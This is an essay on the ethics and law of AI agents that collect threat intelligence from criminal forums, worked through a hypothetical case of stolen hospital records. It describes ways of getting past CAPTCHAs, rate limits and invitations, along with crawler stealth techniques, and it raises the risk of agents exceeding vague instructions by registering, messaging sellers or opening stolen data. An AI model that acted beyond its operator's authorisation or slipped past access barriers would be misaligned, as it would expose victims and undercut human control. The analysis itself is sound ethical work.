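# Research ethics for AI agents that collect intelligence from criminal sources

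## AI agents on criminal sites and the research ethics that applies to them

Threat intelligence is information that defenders gather about attackers, their methods and their targets in order to protect computer systems. Some of it comes from criminal sources, meaning the forums, markets, leak sites and chat channels where people discuss crimes or trade the proceeds. Security companies, academics and police have read these sources for years. They now use AI systems for much of this reading, and a few of those systems also talk to the people there.

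A collection agent is an AI system that decides for itself what to open, save or ask while it gathers threat intelligence. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Flashpoint in which almost half of the organisations were using or piloting agentic AI (AI that plans and carries out several steps by itself) in threat intelligence. Security leaders seemed reluctant to give it unrestricted autonomy.

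That reluctance has an ethical basis as well as a technical one. Research ethics covers what an investigator may do to other people to learn something, and its rules assume a human investigator who can pause before opening a file or sending a message. With a collection agent, software decides whether to open the file or send the message, perhaps hundreds of times an hour.

### What people post and why defenders read it

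*The Dark Side of the Web* (Schröer, Canevascini and colleagues, 2025) divides the raw material of threat intelligence into open sources such as social networks, an organisation's internal data such as logs, and "first-hand" communications from cybercriminals. Google Threat Intelligence's product manual, *Dark Web*, sorts material from criminal sources into four types. Forum posts are long and include tutorials, advertisements for malware, debates about software flaws, and the reputation scores by which criminals judge one another. Messages on the chat service Telegram are short and fast, and suit quick data trades. Pastes are blocks of text on text-sharing sites, typically lists of stolen passwords or keys, and are often the first sign of a break-in. Web content covers everything else, including market listings and the leak sites where ransomware gangs make their announcements.

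Much of the material on criminal sites concerns people who have never heard of those sites. Sanchez Martine (2026), in *Active dark web monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI*, attributes a set of 676 million American records that included Social Security numbers to a single seller. Another seller offered data from shops, schools and healthcare organisations in Russia, Japan, South Korea, Spain and the UK. Tools are also for sale. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes an autonomous hacking tool on criminal forums that runs on stolen AI keys, so somebody else pays for the model.

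Defenders want this material because it can reach them before an attack. A criminal who has broken into a network often sells the access to someone else, and the victim could still cut off that access in the days between the advertisement and the sale. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) says such sites also yield malware samples, techniques still in development, and the aliases and identities of the people involved. Many security organisations had told the Department that gathering threat intelligence was among their most fruitful activities.

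Intelligence from criminal forums is also tedious to collect, and the work continues after police close a forum. After police seized RaidForums in April 2022, BreachForums replaced it. Sanchez Martine recounts that BreachForums survived its founder's arrest in 2023 and returned within weeks after police seized its domains in May 2024. After each move, analysts have to look for the same people at new addresses, under new names and in several languages. Companies and researchers have begun to automate this work.

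### Systems that analyse posts already collected

The AI systems that researchers have built to study criminal sites differ in how much autonomy they have. Some analyse posts already in a database, some choose which pages to visit, and some hold conversations.

Google's dark web service is one of the systems that analyse posts. Wood and Alldridge (2026) announced it on 23 March 2026 in *Bringing dark web intelligence into the AI era*. Gemini, Google's AI model, builds a profile of the customer's business, brands, senior people and technology, then compares incoming posts with that profile. In Wood and Alldridge's example, a broker offers access to a European retailer with $15 billion in annual revenue, including its payroll and logistics portals, without naming the retailer. A keyword search for the name would miss the post, but Gemini can match the revenue, region and type of portal to one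 of the customer's subsidiaries and raise an alert. According to Security Boulevard's *Google Unleashes Gemini AI to Scour Dark Web for Corporate Threats*, the model also draws on Google's human analysts, who track 627 threat groups, when it assesses a seller's reputation.

The announcement puts the volume at "millions" of events a day. Brandon Wood, the product's manager, gave a more exact figure in an interview with the technology news site The Register, "anywhere from eight to 10 million events a day", as quoted in Briefly's *Google unleashes Gemini AI agents on the dark web*. Other outlets gave higher figures, such as the "tens of millions" of posts in The Stack's *Google brings back dark web scans*.

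Google also reports 98% accuracy in internal tests, but its announcement does not define the measure. If it means that the system judges 98 of every 100 events correctly, then at this volume the system misjudges 160,000 to 200,000 a day. A system that never raised an alert could score above 99% on the same measure, because hardly any of ten million posts concern a given customer. Wood told The Register that older keyword tools produce 80 to 90% false positives, but that is presumably a share of alerts, so it cannot be compared with the 98% figure. A customer would want to know how many of Gemini's alerts are right and how many real threats it misses, and neither can be worked out from the 98% figure.

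The evidence shows Gemini reading a very large, constantly refreshed archive, although press coverage described agents working on the dark web itself. Briefly's headline has Google unleashing agents on the dark web, and in PrivacySavvy's *Google Unveils Gemini AI to Scan Dark Web for Cyber Threats* Gemini "starts crawling the dark web". Google Threat Intelligence's *New Dark Web Advanced Searches, Agentic integration with Dark Web* (2026), the release notes from two weeks before the launch, describes natural-language queries over "vast archives" of forum posts, Telegram messages, pastes and markets. Google does collect from live sites, since Sanchez Martine writes of "actively pulling in data" from forums, but none of these Google documents describes Gemini choosing which pages to fetch.

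An agent working in an archive can still do things that matter, such as linking identities and searching stolen records, without contacting anybody. Google's analysis tool, called Agentic, decides which searches to run and which leads to follow. In one investigation that Sanchez Martine describes, it started from a forum user called pepela, who was in a $100 dispute over cloud accounts. It found that pepela had posted the same encrypted-chat address as Spirigatito, the seller of those 676 million records, and concluded that they were the same actor. In another, an analyst asked whether anyone was selling data from the bank Santander. The tool opened samples of leaked data, looked for account numbers in the bank's format, and ended the session with a list of questions that a human team could pursue.

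Academic work in this area also claims more than it tests. *MAD-CTI* (2025), by Shah and Madisetti, presents a team of language-model agents that "independently scrapes, analyzes, and classifies" dark web content. According to a write-up on Ready Tensor, a site where developers publish AI work, one agent translates the page into English, another writes an analysis of it, a third uses the analysis to decide whether the page is relevant, and a fourth files it under hacking, malware, vulnerability or none of these. The two classifying agents don't need to see the page itself, so any mistake in the analysis carries over to their work. The team did nearly 14% better than a single agent. But the agents were tested on labelled pages from an existing dataset, CoDA, and the design has a separate scraping agent to fetch pages. The 14% improvement was in sorting text, which is little evidence of how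 an agent would behave on a live forum.

### Systems that visit sites, and systems that talk

Chinese police researchers found that live sites are harder to read than archives. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, reported in July on a paper that a team at the Criminal Investigation Police University of China had published in May. Login requirements varied from site to site, and CAPTCHA tests and changing defences hampered ordinary crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. The team designed a system to handle separate tasks such as logging in, making lists and downloading images. They also trained a model to translate and assess Chinese-language material, which earlier research had mostly neglected. Software therefore entered the sites, but the trained model was used to interpret the collected material, not to decide where to go.

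An agent that decides what to do next works in a loop. It reasons about what it needs, picks a tool, looks at the result and reasons again. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveys 74 studies and describes agents whose tools include crawlers for Tor, the network that conceals where its users and hidden sites are. Such an agent can follow links from one site to another, so the operator may not know beforehand which sites it will open.

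The survey by Palmieri and colleagues suggests that such agents are still poorly understood. More than twenty of the studies it covers raise hallucination, the invention of false facts, as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system. That study found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that nobody else can reproduce. Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested agentic systems only in benign conditions. Such tests are a poor match for criminal forums, where members have good reason to plant false or manipulative text. For now, they favour using models to help with collection and sorting while human analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decisions.

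The third kind of system joins the discussion. One example is DarkBot, which Bossi, Saccani and colleagues ran on live forums (*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, 2026). They justify building it by arguing that criminals have grown wary of mass collection and moved their valuable discussions to private spaces, so only reading posts yields less than it used to.

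Operators delegate different decisions to each kind of system. A system that analyses posts judges what they mean and whom they concern, and a person can check that judgement before anyone acts on it. An agent that chooses which pages to visit may already have copied a stolen file by the time anyone looks at the log. If an agent can also message strangers, its messages are even harder to take back. Vendors call all of these systems agents, so product labels are a poor guide to what the operator is delegating.

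### A hospital's patient records

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Ohio receives an anonymous email claiming that its patient records are for sale. The hospital hires an American security company, and an analyst there gives a collection agent one instruction, to find out whether the records are for sale.

The agent first searches the company's archive of collected posts and finds a nine-day-old advertisement. The seller is offering 310,000 patient records from "a teaching hospital, Midwest, 900 beds". They give a price and a contact address, and promise registered forum members a free sample. The hospital's description fits the client, but also three other hospitals.

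The agent has learned all it can from the archive. Its browser can reach Tor sites, and it could visit the forum, register, open the sample, write to the seller or offer to buy. Each of these steps would bring it closer to an answer, but the analyst's instruction neither permits nor forbids any of them.

### The Menlo principles and the people affected

Security research has its own ethical framework for such choices, which *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) set out after sixteen months of workshops. The framework, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding document of American ethics for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

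Respect for persons requires that people take part in research voluntarily and after learning what it involves. It also protects people who are affected by the research without being its target, and people who cannot decide for themselves. In the hospital case, neither the seller nor the patients have consented. The seller does not know that the agent exists, and the patients, some of them children or too ill to decide, do not know that their records were stolen.

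Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, to maximise probable benefits and minimise probable harms, and to assess both systematically. The benefit here could be large, because a hospital that learns of the theft can close the breach and warn its patients. But every further copy of the records could also leak, including a copy on the security company's servers.

Justice requires equal consideration of each person and a fair distribution of burdens and benefits. It is easy to overlook when a paying client sets the task. Suppose the agent discovers that the records belong to one of the three other hospitals, none of which has hired anyone. The answer to the client's question is then no, but the other hospital's patients have as strong an interest in a warning as the client's patients would have had.

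Dittrich and Kenneally added respect for law and public interest as a separate principle because many laws govern communications and data, these laws vary between countries and sometimes conflict, and the law can diverge from the public interest. The principle calls for legal due diligence, transparency about methods and results, and accountability for actions. An AI agent cannot be accountable in this sense, so the duty has to fall on people, and it is not obvious which ones.

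*The Menlo Report* requires a systematic account of who could be affected before anyone applies its principles. The traditional rules protect "human subjects", and researchers who study computers or data have often disagreed about whether their work involves any. Dittrich and Kenneally ask instead whether the activity could harm people, directly or indirectly. They were particularly concerned about the speed and scale of computing and the distance it puts between researchers and the people they affect, all of which a collection agent increases.

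In the hospital case, the victims come first. They are the patients, and the hospital's staff if their details are in the files. In the Menlo Report's terms, victims of computer crime are "non-subjects", people the researchers are not studying but still owe a duty of care.

The forum's members are harder to classify, because not all of them are criminals. The Justice Department notes that some threads on such forums discuss general questions about coding and malware. Security staff often take part under invented names, and the Department warns that federal investigators may not be able to tell them readily from the criminals. An agent that reads only posts is unlikely to do better. If it wrongly links two accounts, as a tool like Google's could, it may attribute a crime to a student or to an analyst at a rival firm. *The Menlo Report* gives little guidance on this point. Its entry on malicious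 actors covers the harm they might do with published research, but not the harm that research might do to them or to people mistaken for them.

Dittrich and Kenneally suggest that network and platform owners may sometimes consent on behalf of users whom the researcher cannot reach, but they had ordinary owners in mind. Nobody would accept the administrator of a market in stolen data as a guardian of its users' interests, still less those of the patients whose data is sold there. Some operators, however, host both lawful and unlawful discussion, and an agent that floods a site with requests burdens everyone on it.

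Police may already be watching the seller, and a clumsy approach by the agent could spoil their case. Researchers are also at risk, because the people they deal with may retaliate and an agent's mistake can expose the company behind it.

*The Menlo Report* is not binding. It recommends no enforcement mechanism and is not official policy of the department that funded it. Dittrich and Kenneally wrote it for corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, and they see a role for an ethics board, a committee that reviews research before it begins. The analyst in Ohio can use its principles to identify what to weigh, but not to settle whether the agent may open the sample.

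### The Justice Department's guidance

The fullest official advice on American criminal law for such an analyst is a Justice Department document from February 2020. The Department's Cybersecurity Unit wrote it after private organisations asked whether their intelligence gathering was legal. The unit works through scenarios, from reading a forum without posting to buying back stolen data, and estimates the legal risk of each. The advice on particular acts is often specific, so it helps to know its limits in advance.

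The Department states in the document's first footnote that the document confers no rights and does not have the force of law. A company that followed it fully could still face prosecution, and a court could interpret the statutes differently. The Department adds that small changes in the facts can substantially change the analysis, and it urges readers to consult a lawyer.

The guidance also covers only private actors, so a police force running the same agent would need separate advice. It deals only with US federal criminal law, and leaves out state law, civil liability, regulation and the law of other countries. That omits a good deal of the law that applies to the Ohio hospital, including most of the rules on health data privacy. European law may also apply if the forum's server or the seller is in Europe.

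It also assumes that the practitioner wants the information solely for legitimate cybersecurity purposes and has no criminal intent or motive. When an employee reads a forum, this assumption is about the employee's own intent. An agent has no intent that a prosecutor could readily examine, so the operator's instructions and records would probably have to show the purpose of the search.

Finally, the guidance covers forums for computer crime and stolen data, but not those that deal in illicit drugs or child sexual abuse material. The Department excludes abuse material because federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access it, or to knowingly receive or possess it, so even reading without posting can be an offence. A human analyst who sees where a link leads can decline to click it, but an agent that follows links from one hidden site to the next needs a rule that stops it before the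 page loads. The instruction about the hospital's records contains no such rule.

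## Where passive observation ends

The agent in Ohio has so far searched only its own company's archive. The least intrusive thing it could do on the live forum is read. Researchers call this passive observation, which means reading and recording what others have openly posted without communicating with them or getting past a barrier. Law and research ethics both tend to treat it more leniently than other work on criminal sources, so operators have a reason to apply the term too broadly.

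The definition contains three tests. An agent passes the silence test if it says nothing to anyone. It passes the no-effect test if everyone on the site behaves as they would have without it. It passes the open-access test if it reads only what the site shows to every visitor. A person who opens a public thread, reads it and leaves passes all three.

Other agents meet some of the conditions for passive observation but not all of them. A crawler that requests thousands of pages an hour is silent, but it may slow the site for everyone else. An agent that logs in with a stolen password can read a private board without posting or changing anything, but the posts it reads are not open. An agent that writes "thanks" under a tutorial is no longer silent, though it has probably changed nothing.

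The tests give different results because they guard against different harms. Requiring silence keeps the agent from deceiving or manipulating people. Requiring that it have no effect on the site protects other users and keeps the findings sound, since an agent that stirs up a discussion is partly studying its own influence. Limiting it to openly accessible material respects people's choice of audience. Passing one test is therefore little evidence that an agent would pass the others.

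### Reading and asking under American law

The Department of Justice's guidance begins with "lurking", which means reading and collecting openly posted messages without communicating with anyone. A practitioner who does only this runs "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". The same is true under an invented name, provided the practitioner gains access in an authorised way and does not use the name for fraud or another crime. Using a real person's identity could bring criminal or civil trouble. Screenshots and similar methods of saving posts may avoid legal problems if they do not bypass the site's security features.

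According to the Department, a practitioner who posts general questions faces "only marginal legal risk", but the risk rises substantially if the questions appear to solicit a crime. "Does anyone still buy hospital records?" is a general question, whereas "Who can get me this hospital's records?" looks like a request for a break-in, even if the person asking doesn't want the records. Someone who asks for advice without meaning to use it criminally is unlikely to have committed an offence, but police watching the forum see only the question and may open an investigation.

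The Department notes that few federal solicitation laws could apply to computer crime and that many states have their own, so a question that carries little risk under federal law may carry more in a particular state. An agent words its own questions, and a small change of wording can make curiosity look like solicitation, so an operator who approves "asking around" has not approved the wording of any particular question.

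### When contact becomes a relationship

British rules for police and other public authorities depend more on the relationship behind a question than on the question itself. The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) defines a covert source as a person who sets up or maintains a relationship for a hidden purpose, such as obtaining information, or who secretly uses a relationship to obtain it. The purpose is hidden if the person acts in a way calculated to keep the other party unaware of it. The code does not cover companies and universities acting on their own account.

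Even a single sale can create a relationship, depending on the circumstances. The code gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to children. If he sells openly to any child, one who makes a test purchase has probably not formed a relationship with him. But if he sells only to children he has come to trust, and an operative visits several times to befriend him, the operative has formed a covert relationship with him.

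The online examples follow the same reasoning. A tax officer who buys one item on an auction site, without writing privately to the seller, forms no covert relationship. If the tax authority sends a member of the public to buy from several websites and engage with the sellers to learn who they are, that person needs to be covered by an authorisation. Registering on a site under a false name does not in itself create a relationship, and neither does a "like" or a "follow". A friend request that the site requires for entry may not create one either. Joining a chat room to interact with a criminal group and learn about its crimes probably does create one.

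Intention therefore matters before anyone sends a message. An officer who joins a site intending to draw information out of its members should already have the authorisation. With a collection agent, it is hard to know whose intention to examine. An analyst may have asked only a question about some hospital records, and nine steps later the agent may decide that the quickest way to answer it is to write to the seller.

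The legal definition also begins with "a person", and software is not a person. But the Home Office advises anyone acting for a public authority to consider an authorisation before interacting online with people who could not reasonably know their true identity. On a natural reading, that covers an officer who uses an agent to talk to them. The code's reason for caution also applies. The right to private life includes forming relationships with others, so covertly manipulating a relationship may interfere with that right even if it yields no private information.

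### When silent reading becomes surveillance

A separate UK code, the *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, last updated in February 2024, can apply even to an agent that never speaks. It covers directed surveillance, which is covert, planned observation that is carried out for a specific investigation and is likely to yield private information about someone. Reading websites can qualify. People who post to a wide audience have a weaker claim to privacy, but they did not post so that investigators could secretly study them.

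A quick look to see whether a site or profile is of interest is unlikely to need authorisation. Persistent study of one person, or systematic collection of information about a person or group, may need it. The code compares officers who drive past a café once to photograph its front with officers who return repeatedly to learn who uses it and when. Each visit reveals little, but together the visits show a pattern in somebody's life. Even a single visit may need authorisation if the officer intends to build a profile of someone's habits and associates.

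An automated tool that searches for terms common in online crime will not normally need authorisation, because its attention to any individual is cursory. Officers should consider seeking authorisation once they add a name or other identifier to the search. An agent that chooses its own searches can move from general terms to a specific person from one query to the next. It might search for "hospital records for sale", find a seller and search for everything the seller has written before an analyst has looked at the first result.

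Private operators do not need these authorisations. One reason for holding the police to stricter rules is that they can arrest people and private operators cannot. But a company can pass a profile to the police or sell it to clients, and the person in the profile is no less exposed than if the police had compiled it.

### Invented names, likes and long watches

The most common hard case is registration under an invented name. In *A tight scrape*, Turk, Pastrana and Collier described their automated collection from 26 forums, 16 of which required an account. An agent that refused to register would have missed most of them. Registering through a form that accepts anyone still counts as passive observation, because the agent bypasses no restriction and sends nothing to the members. It does involve a small deception of the administrator. The account may also let the agent post, so an operator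 who only wants it to read should disable posting.

Researchers already stretch the term "passive observation" to include paying for access. For *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of services that disguise malware, researchers paid the forum exploit.in its registration fee for "observational access". They did not interact with members, but the forum received their money, so it is hard to argue that they had no effect.

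Some sites make visitors do something before they can read everything, such as clicking "like" to reveal a seller's contact address. The British code would not treat that click as a relationship, but it is still a message that the seller and others can see. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) describes forums where members award each other reputation points, which may signal trust. If a "like" adds to such a score, the agent makes the seller look slightly more reliable to later buyers. A compulsory reply is worse, because the agent has to invent something to say. One forum in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) required $147 and 100 posts for fuller access, and the researchers declined. An operator may be able to justify a "like" or a reply, but should justify it as contact, not as passive observation.

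An agent that follows one member for months can pass all three tests, because it says nothing, changes nothing and reads only open posts. British police would probably need authorisation for the same work. The tests cover what the agent does on the site but not the data that accumulates in the operator's database. Passive work can therefore be intrusive, and it seems better to accept this than to redefine "passive". Automation makes the problem larger, because an analyst who watches one seller for six months gives up other work, whereas an agent could watch every seller on the forum.

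Heavy crawling can harm bystanders even if the crawler never posts or messages anyone. Criminal sites often sit on Tor, where volunteers' machines relay everyone's traffic. *THREAT/crawl* (2022) warns that a crawler can degrade the network for other users, including people trying to avoid surveillance. This is a reason to limit crawling even for researchers who have no sympathy for the forum. Turk and colleagues recommend opening only a few connections at a time and running a Tor relay to give capacity back. For *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse* (2024), researchers fetched fewer than five pages a minute from a directory of Telegram groups and repeated the crawl only once a week. They also told Telegram's support staff what they were doing but got no reply.

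Slowing a crawler down helps avoid harm to a forum, but it also makes the crawler harder for an administrator to notice and refuse. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (2026), the crawler imitates human behaviour to avoid disrupting the site. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* limited its crawlers' bandwidth both to avoid disruption and to stay hidden.

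### The case for reading whatever is public

Turk and colleagues give a fairly complete argument that careful collection of public posts is justified. The posts are already public, so copying them into a research database does not add to what the public can see. People who write on a public forum are unlikely to expect privacy. Collecting the posts benefits society because several important developments in cybercrime began in such forums. Researchers cannot obtain consent from the members, and the British Society of Criminology's ethics statement does not always require it for public online data.

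The claim that the posts are public is truer of some forums than of others. Of the 26 forums, 16 required an account, and nine kept some content for members with a paid upgrade or a sufficient reputation. Turk and colleagues also assume that the administrators do not want researchers scraping their sites, and much of the paper lists defences against scraping and ways around them. Still, if any stranger can join in a few minutes, members can hardly believe that only people they trust are reading. The claim therefore holds for the parts of a forum that any newcomer can read.

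The premise about privacy covers the people who post but not the people they post about. Hughes and colleagues point out that public posts may contain personal details that someone published to expose another person. The hospital's patients never chose to make their records public, and those records are just as private after a thief advertises them.

There is good evidence that collecting from criminal forums has social benefit, though the benefit varies by forum. *You Might Have Known It Earlier* (Paladini, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 million forum posts with 75,000 security reports and news articles from 2002 to 2023. About 65% of the security terms extracted, such as the names of malware, appeared on the forums first. But the share of posts relevant to threat intelligence ranged from 0.07% on one forum to almost 30% on another. An operator should therefore be able to say why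 a particular forum is worth collecting from.

Of the premises behind academic research, the one about consent applies least well to a collection agent. Hughes and colleagues explain that researchers use the criminologists' statement to justify work on collective behaviour that does not aim to identify individuals. *TeleHunt* (2026), a study of criminal communities on Telegram, relies on that statement, analysed its data in aggregate and de-anonymised nobody. An agent looking for the person selling a hospital's records is focused on an individual. Protecting the patients may well justify the search, but the operator has to make that argument separately because the academic justification does not cover it.

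Academics disagree about whether passive work needs approval from an ethics board. Of the 99 papers on cybercrime communities that Hughes and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported approval and six an exemption. The rest mentioned neither. The board that approved Turk and colleagues' data collection requires separate approval for each project that analyses the data. This seems right, since analysis can reveal relationships that no single post shows.

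### A permanent record of everyone

Anyone may read a public post, but an archive keeps it long after most readers have forgotten it and makes it searchable. CrimeBB, a collection that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre offers to academics under a legal agreement, holds over 100 million posts from 34 forums and goes back more than 20 years. Members and moderators sometimes delete old posts, and Hughes and colleagues note that such repositories have restored some missing threads. A boast that a teenager posted in 2009 and later deleted may still be in the collection. A copy can outlast the original, and anyone with access can search it in seconds, so the claim that a copy adds nothing to the public realm does not answer the objection to archiving.

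Much of what these archives hold has no value to defenders. Paladini and colleagues drew mainly on CrimeBB and had posts from about three million users. Their classifier found just under two million posts relevant to threat intelligence, or roughly 2% of the total. The rest included conversations about sport and video games. Automated discovery widens collection further. *TeleHunt* started from 86 known communities and in two weeks found 6,022 on Telegram. It classified 3,471 of them as cybercriminal, leaving more than 2,500 that were not.

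Such collections can harm innocent people who appear in them. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of the criminal connections of members of an internet marketing forum, warns that this kind of research can wrongly label people as cybercriminals and draw police attention to them. An agent working through a whole archive could repeat the mistake thousands of times.

A good reason to keep archives is that nobody knows in advance which posts will matter. Paladini and colleagues traced DarkComet, a program for controlling other people's computers, to forum discussions in 2008. It became notorious in 2012, when the public learned that the Syrian government had used it to spy on activists. An analyst who each year deleted the posts that seemed unimportant might well have lost the program's early history.

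Some researchers collect less than they could. *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse* excluded groups that automatically delete their messages and groups whose administrators refused or ignored a request to join. It also stored no images or files. *A Glimpse of the Matrix (Extended Version)* (2019), a study of an ordinary chat network, let users opt out by expelling the crawler from a room, which happened 12 times. Neither practice would work unchanged on a criminal market, where any seller could escape scrutiny by switching on automatic deletion.

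The objection is a good argument against indiscriminate storage but not against reading, and an operator can still limit what the agent keeps. A simple crawler saves every page it reaches, but an agent can save only the threads relevant to its task. The operator could also set a date for deleting old material and require a person's approval before the agent compiles everything one member has written. These limits would occasionally lose a find like DarkComet. That loss is acceptable for a company with one client and one question, but a research archive with controlled access has a stronger case for keeping everything.

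### Whether collection drives members away

A crawler might pass the no-effect test on every visit and still help to change the forum. If members learn that dozens of companies copy everything they write, they may move their serious conversations to private channels. Defenders would then lose a source, and those who followed the members could no longer just read, because they would need invitations and false identities to get in. Each operator would suffer only a small part of this harm, so it would have little reason to limit its crawling.

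The evidence for this is suggestive. Paladini and colleagues measured how much earlier new terms appeared on forums than in published reports. For each year up to 2012, the median lead for terms that first appeared on forums that year was between four and nearly nine years. The lead then shrank, and by 2016 the typical new term appeared in reports first. The number of forum posts also seems to have fallen since early 2022. Paladini and colleagues conclude that the communities are "probably" moving to other platforms such as Telegram.

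Some of that decline comes from the way they measured it. They compared each year's new forum terms with all their reports, which ran from 2002 to April 2023. A term that first appeared on a forum in 2021 could be little more than two years ahead of the reports, but up to 19 years behind them. For a term from 2003, the limits were roughly reversed. The median would therefore have fallen even if forum members' behaviour had not changed.

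The study also did not test whether collection was the cause. Paladini and colleagues mention police action, new messaging apps and better monitoring by the security industry as other possible explanations. Bossi and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, state the link more firmly when they argue for DarkBot, which talks to forum members, but they offer no new measurements of it. Hughes and colleagues describe a related "observer effect", in which members may change their habits or leave once they know that someone has leaked the forum's database. But a leak exposes private messages and account details, so it should frighten members more than the copying of public posts.

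Mass collection may well push some members into private channels, but nobody has shown how many. That possibility is reason enough to avoid needlessly collecting the same material twice. If a well-run archive already covers a forum, another company's crawler adds load to the site and makes members more suspicious, but finds little new. The argument is weaker against an agent that reads a few pages for a specific purpose, because members are unlikely to notice it among the other visitors.

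### Reading the hospital listing

Suppose the forum in the hospital case shows its sale listings to any visitor. The agent loads the nine-day-old advertisement once from the live site and saves the text with the date and time. It has not communicated with anyone, strained the site or bypassed any barrier. Under the American guidance, the company runs practically no risk of federal prosecution for this. British police doing the same might have to consider an authorisation before saving the seller's details, because they would be recording them for a specific investigation.

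The visit is worth making. The advertisement is still up and the seller has cut the price, which suggests that the records may not have sold. The client may still have time to act if it is the victim. The agent can reasonably look through the seller's other open posts for anything that identifies the hospital. It has no good reason to log when the seller is online or to save unrelated chatter from people who replied, and the analyst should rule out both now.

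The agent can't tell from any of this which of the four hospitals the records came from. The free sample, which any registered member can open, might identify the hospital. If the agent registered under an invented name, it would still only be reading open posts without taking part. But opening the sample would put patients' records on the company's computers, and the rules on passive observation were not written to cover whether the company may hold them.

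## Access barriers and agents that try to get past them

The agent could read the hospital's listing because the forum showed it to every visitor. Other forums put their listings behind a login, a puzzle or an invitation. An agent that meets one of these barriers must stop or find a way past it, and some ways of doing so are crimes.

Access is authorised when a visitor enters by a route that the site's administrators intended and meets the conditions they set. A researcher has authorised access after registering under an invented name on a form that accepts anyone, but not after logging in with a stolen password.

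### Seven barriers, from requests to locks

The table ranks the barriers an agent is likely to meet by how firmly each keeps out unauthorized visitors. The Department of Justice gives no specific advice on the weakest three, though its general warnings may apply to them.

| Barrier | What the visitor meets | The Department's advice |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A file asking crawlers to leave certain pages alone | Nothing specific; ignoring a site's access policies can raise legal questions |
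| Rate limit | A cap on how many pages one visitor can fetch in a given time | Nothing specific; the same warning may apply |
| CAPTCHA | A puzzle meant to admit people and keep out software | Nothing specific; avoid bypassing security features |
| Registration | A form asking for a username and password | An invented name is acceptable; a real person's identity is risky |
| Invitation | A member or administrator who must admit the newcomer | Use credentials that the forum itself provides |
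| Proof of criminal standing | A demand for malware, stolen data or evidence of a crime | Complying may put the practitioner in legal jeopardy |
| Password | An account or area that belongs to someone else | Stolen credentials and software exploits may break federal law |

A robots.txt file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it without bypassing any defence. A site enforces a rate limit automatically, but an agent could still evade it by spreading its requests over many addresses. Doing so would hide the agent's activity from the administrators as well as burden the site.

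CAPTCHAs pose a problem for AI agents because they exist to keep software out. An agent that solves one passes itself off as a person. If an analyst solves it and returns the session to the agent, software still gets onto the site, but at least a person has seen where the agent is going.

Unlike open registration, an invitation requires somebody to decide to admit a particular member. An agent can usually get an invitation only by winning that person's trust under a false identity, which raises ethical questions about deception as well as access. The researchers who built DarkBot kept it out of closed forums.

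Of the ways an agent might get past an access barrier, offering proof of criminal standing is the hardest to justify. Some administrators require newcomers to buy or hand over malware or stolen personal data. An agent that handed over stolen data would harm the people it describes before reading any posts.

Someone can have a working password without having permission to use it. The Department cites a 2009 ruling against a husband who opened his wife's email with her password but without her consent.

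### What American law treats as unauthorised

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer misuse, can apply to computers outside the United States, so a company can't assume that a forum's server is exempt because it is abroad. The Department of Justice considers using credentials issued by the forum's administrators the best way to avoid legal trouble over access. Exploiting a software flaw to take data from the server could violate the Act, and planting a program there to intercept messages could violate the Wiretap Act.

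A forum's written rules are harder to assess. The Department warns that entering a forum against its policies may raise questions under the Act. If every breach of a forum's policies violated the Act, a gang could make research on its forum a crime by adding "no researchers" to its terms of use.

The Department does not go that far, and contrasts two rulings from the same federal appeals court. *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019) concerned a company that copied public profiles. The court held that scraping a publicly accessible site did not violate the Act when the scraper had not circumvented access permissions. *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) concerned a pilot's restricted website. The court discussed how restrictions on a site might affect whether access was lawful, but those remarks carry less authority because they were not necessary to its decision.

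A forum with open registration falls somewhere between these cases. The registration form restricts access, but any stranger can complete it, so an agent that gives a false name but otherwise answers honestly is probably closer to *hiQ*. Courts have continued to interpret the Act since the guidance appeared in 2020, so a company would need current legal advice before relying on this view.

### How forums resist crawlers

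The crawler *THREAT/crawl*, built by two researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in 2022, shows what collecting from a defended site involves. Administrators recognise crawlers by the number and order of pages they fetch and by technical details of their browsers. They may then slow the visitor down, present CAPTCHAs or ban the account. On a closed forum, a ban can waste the months or years spent establishing an identity. Some forums also change the hidden labels on their pages so that a program can't find the posts.

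*THREAT/crawl* imitates a patient human reader. It waits between 5 and 15 seconds before most page changes, opens threads in random order and takes breaks. Within a thread, it pauses for as long as a person would need to read the text, usually at 180 to 240 words a minute. When it meets a CAPTCHA, it stops and asks the user to solve it.

With their ethics board's approval, the researchers tested the tool on seven live forums, and it crawled four. It failed on two because of technical faults and on one because the forum's protection service blocked visitors coming through Tor. Another forum showed posts only to members who had "liked" them and replied, so the researchers wrote a script to do both, which worked but counted as contact.

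The researchers acknowledge that stealthy collection may violate a forum's terms of service. They argue that the benefits of studying cybercrime generally outweigh the remaining risks, and leave the decision in each case to the user and an ethics board. The tool can also skip threads containing chosen keywords, a feature the researchers used to avoid intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

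*THREAT/crawl* suggests, as future work, that commercial services could solve the CAPTCHAs. This would weaken human control by removing a regular occasion for a person to look at what the crawler is doing. The loss might be modest with this tool, because it follows a fixed procedure and fails when the procedure doesn't work. But an agent that reasons about obstacles may try something its operator never considered.

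### Agents that attacked ordinary websites

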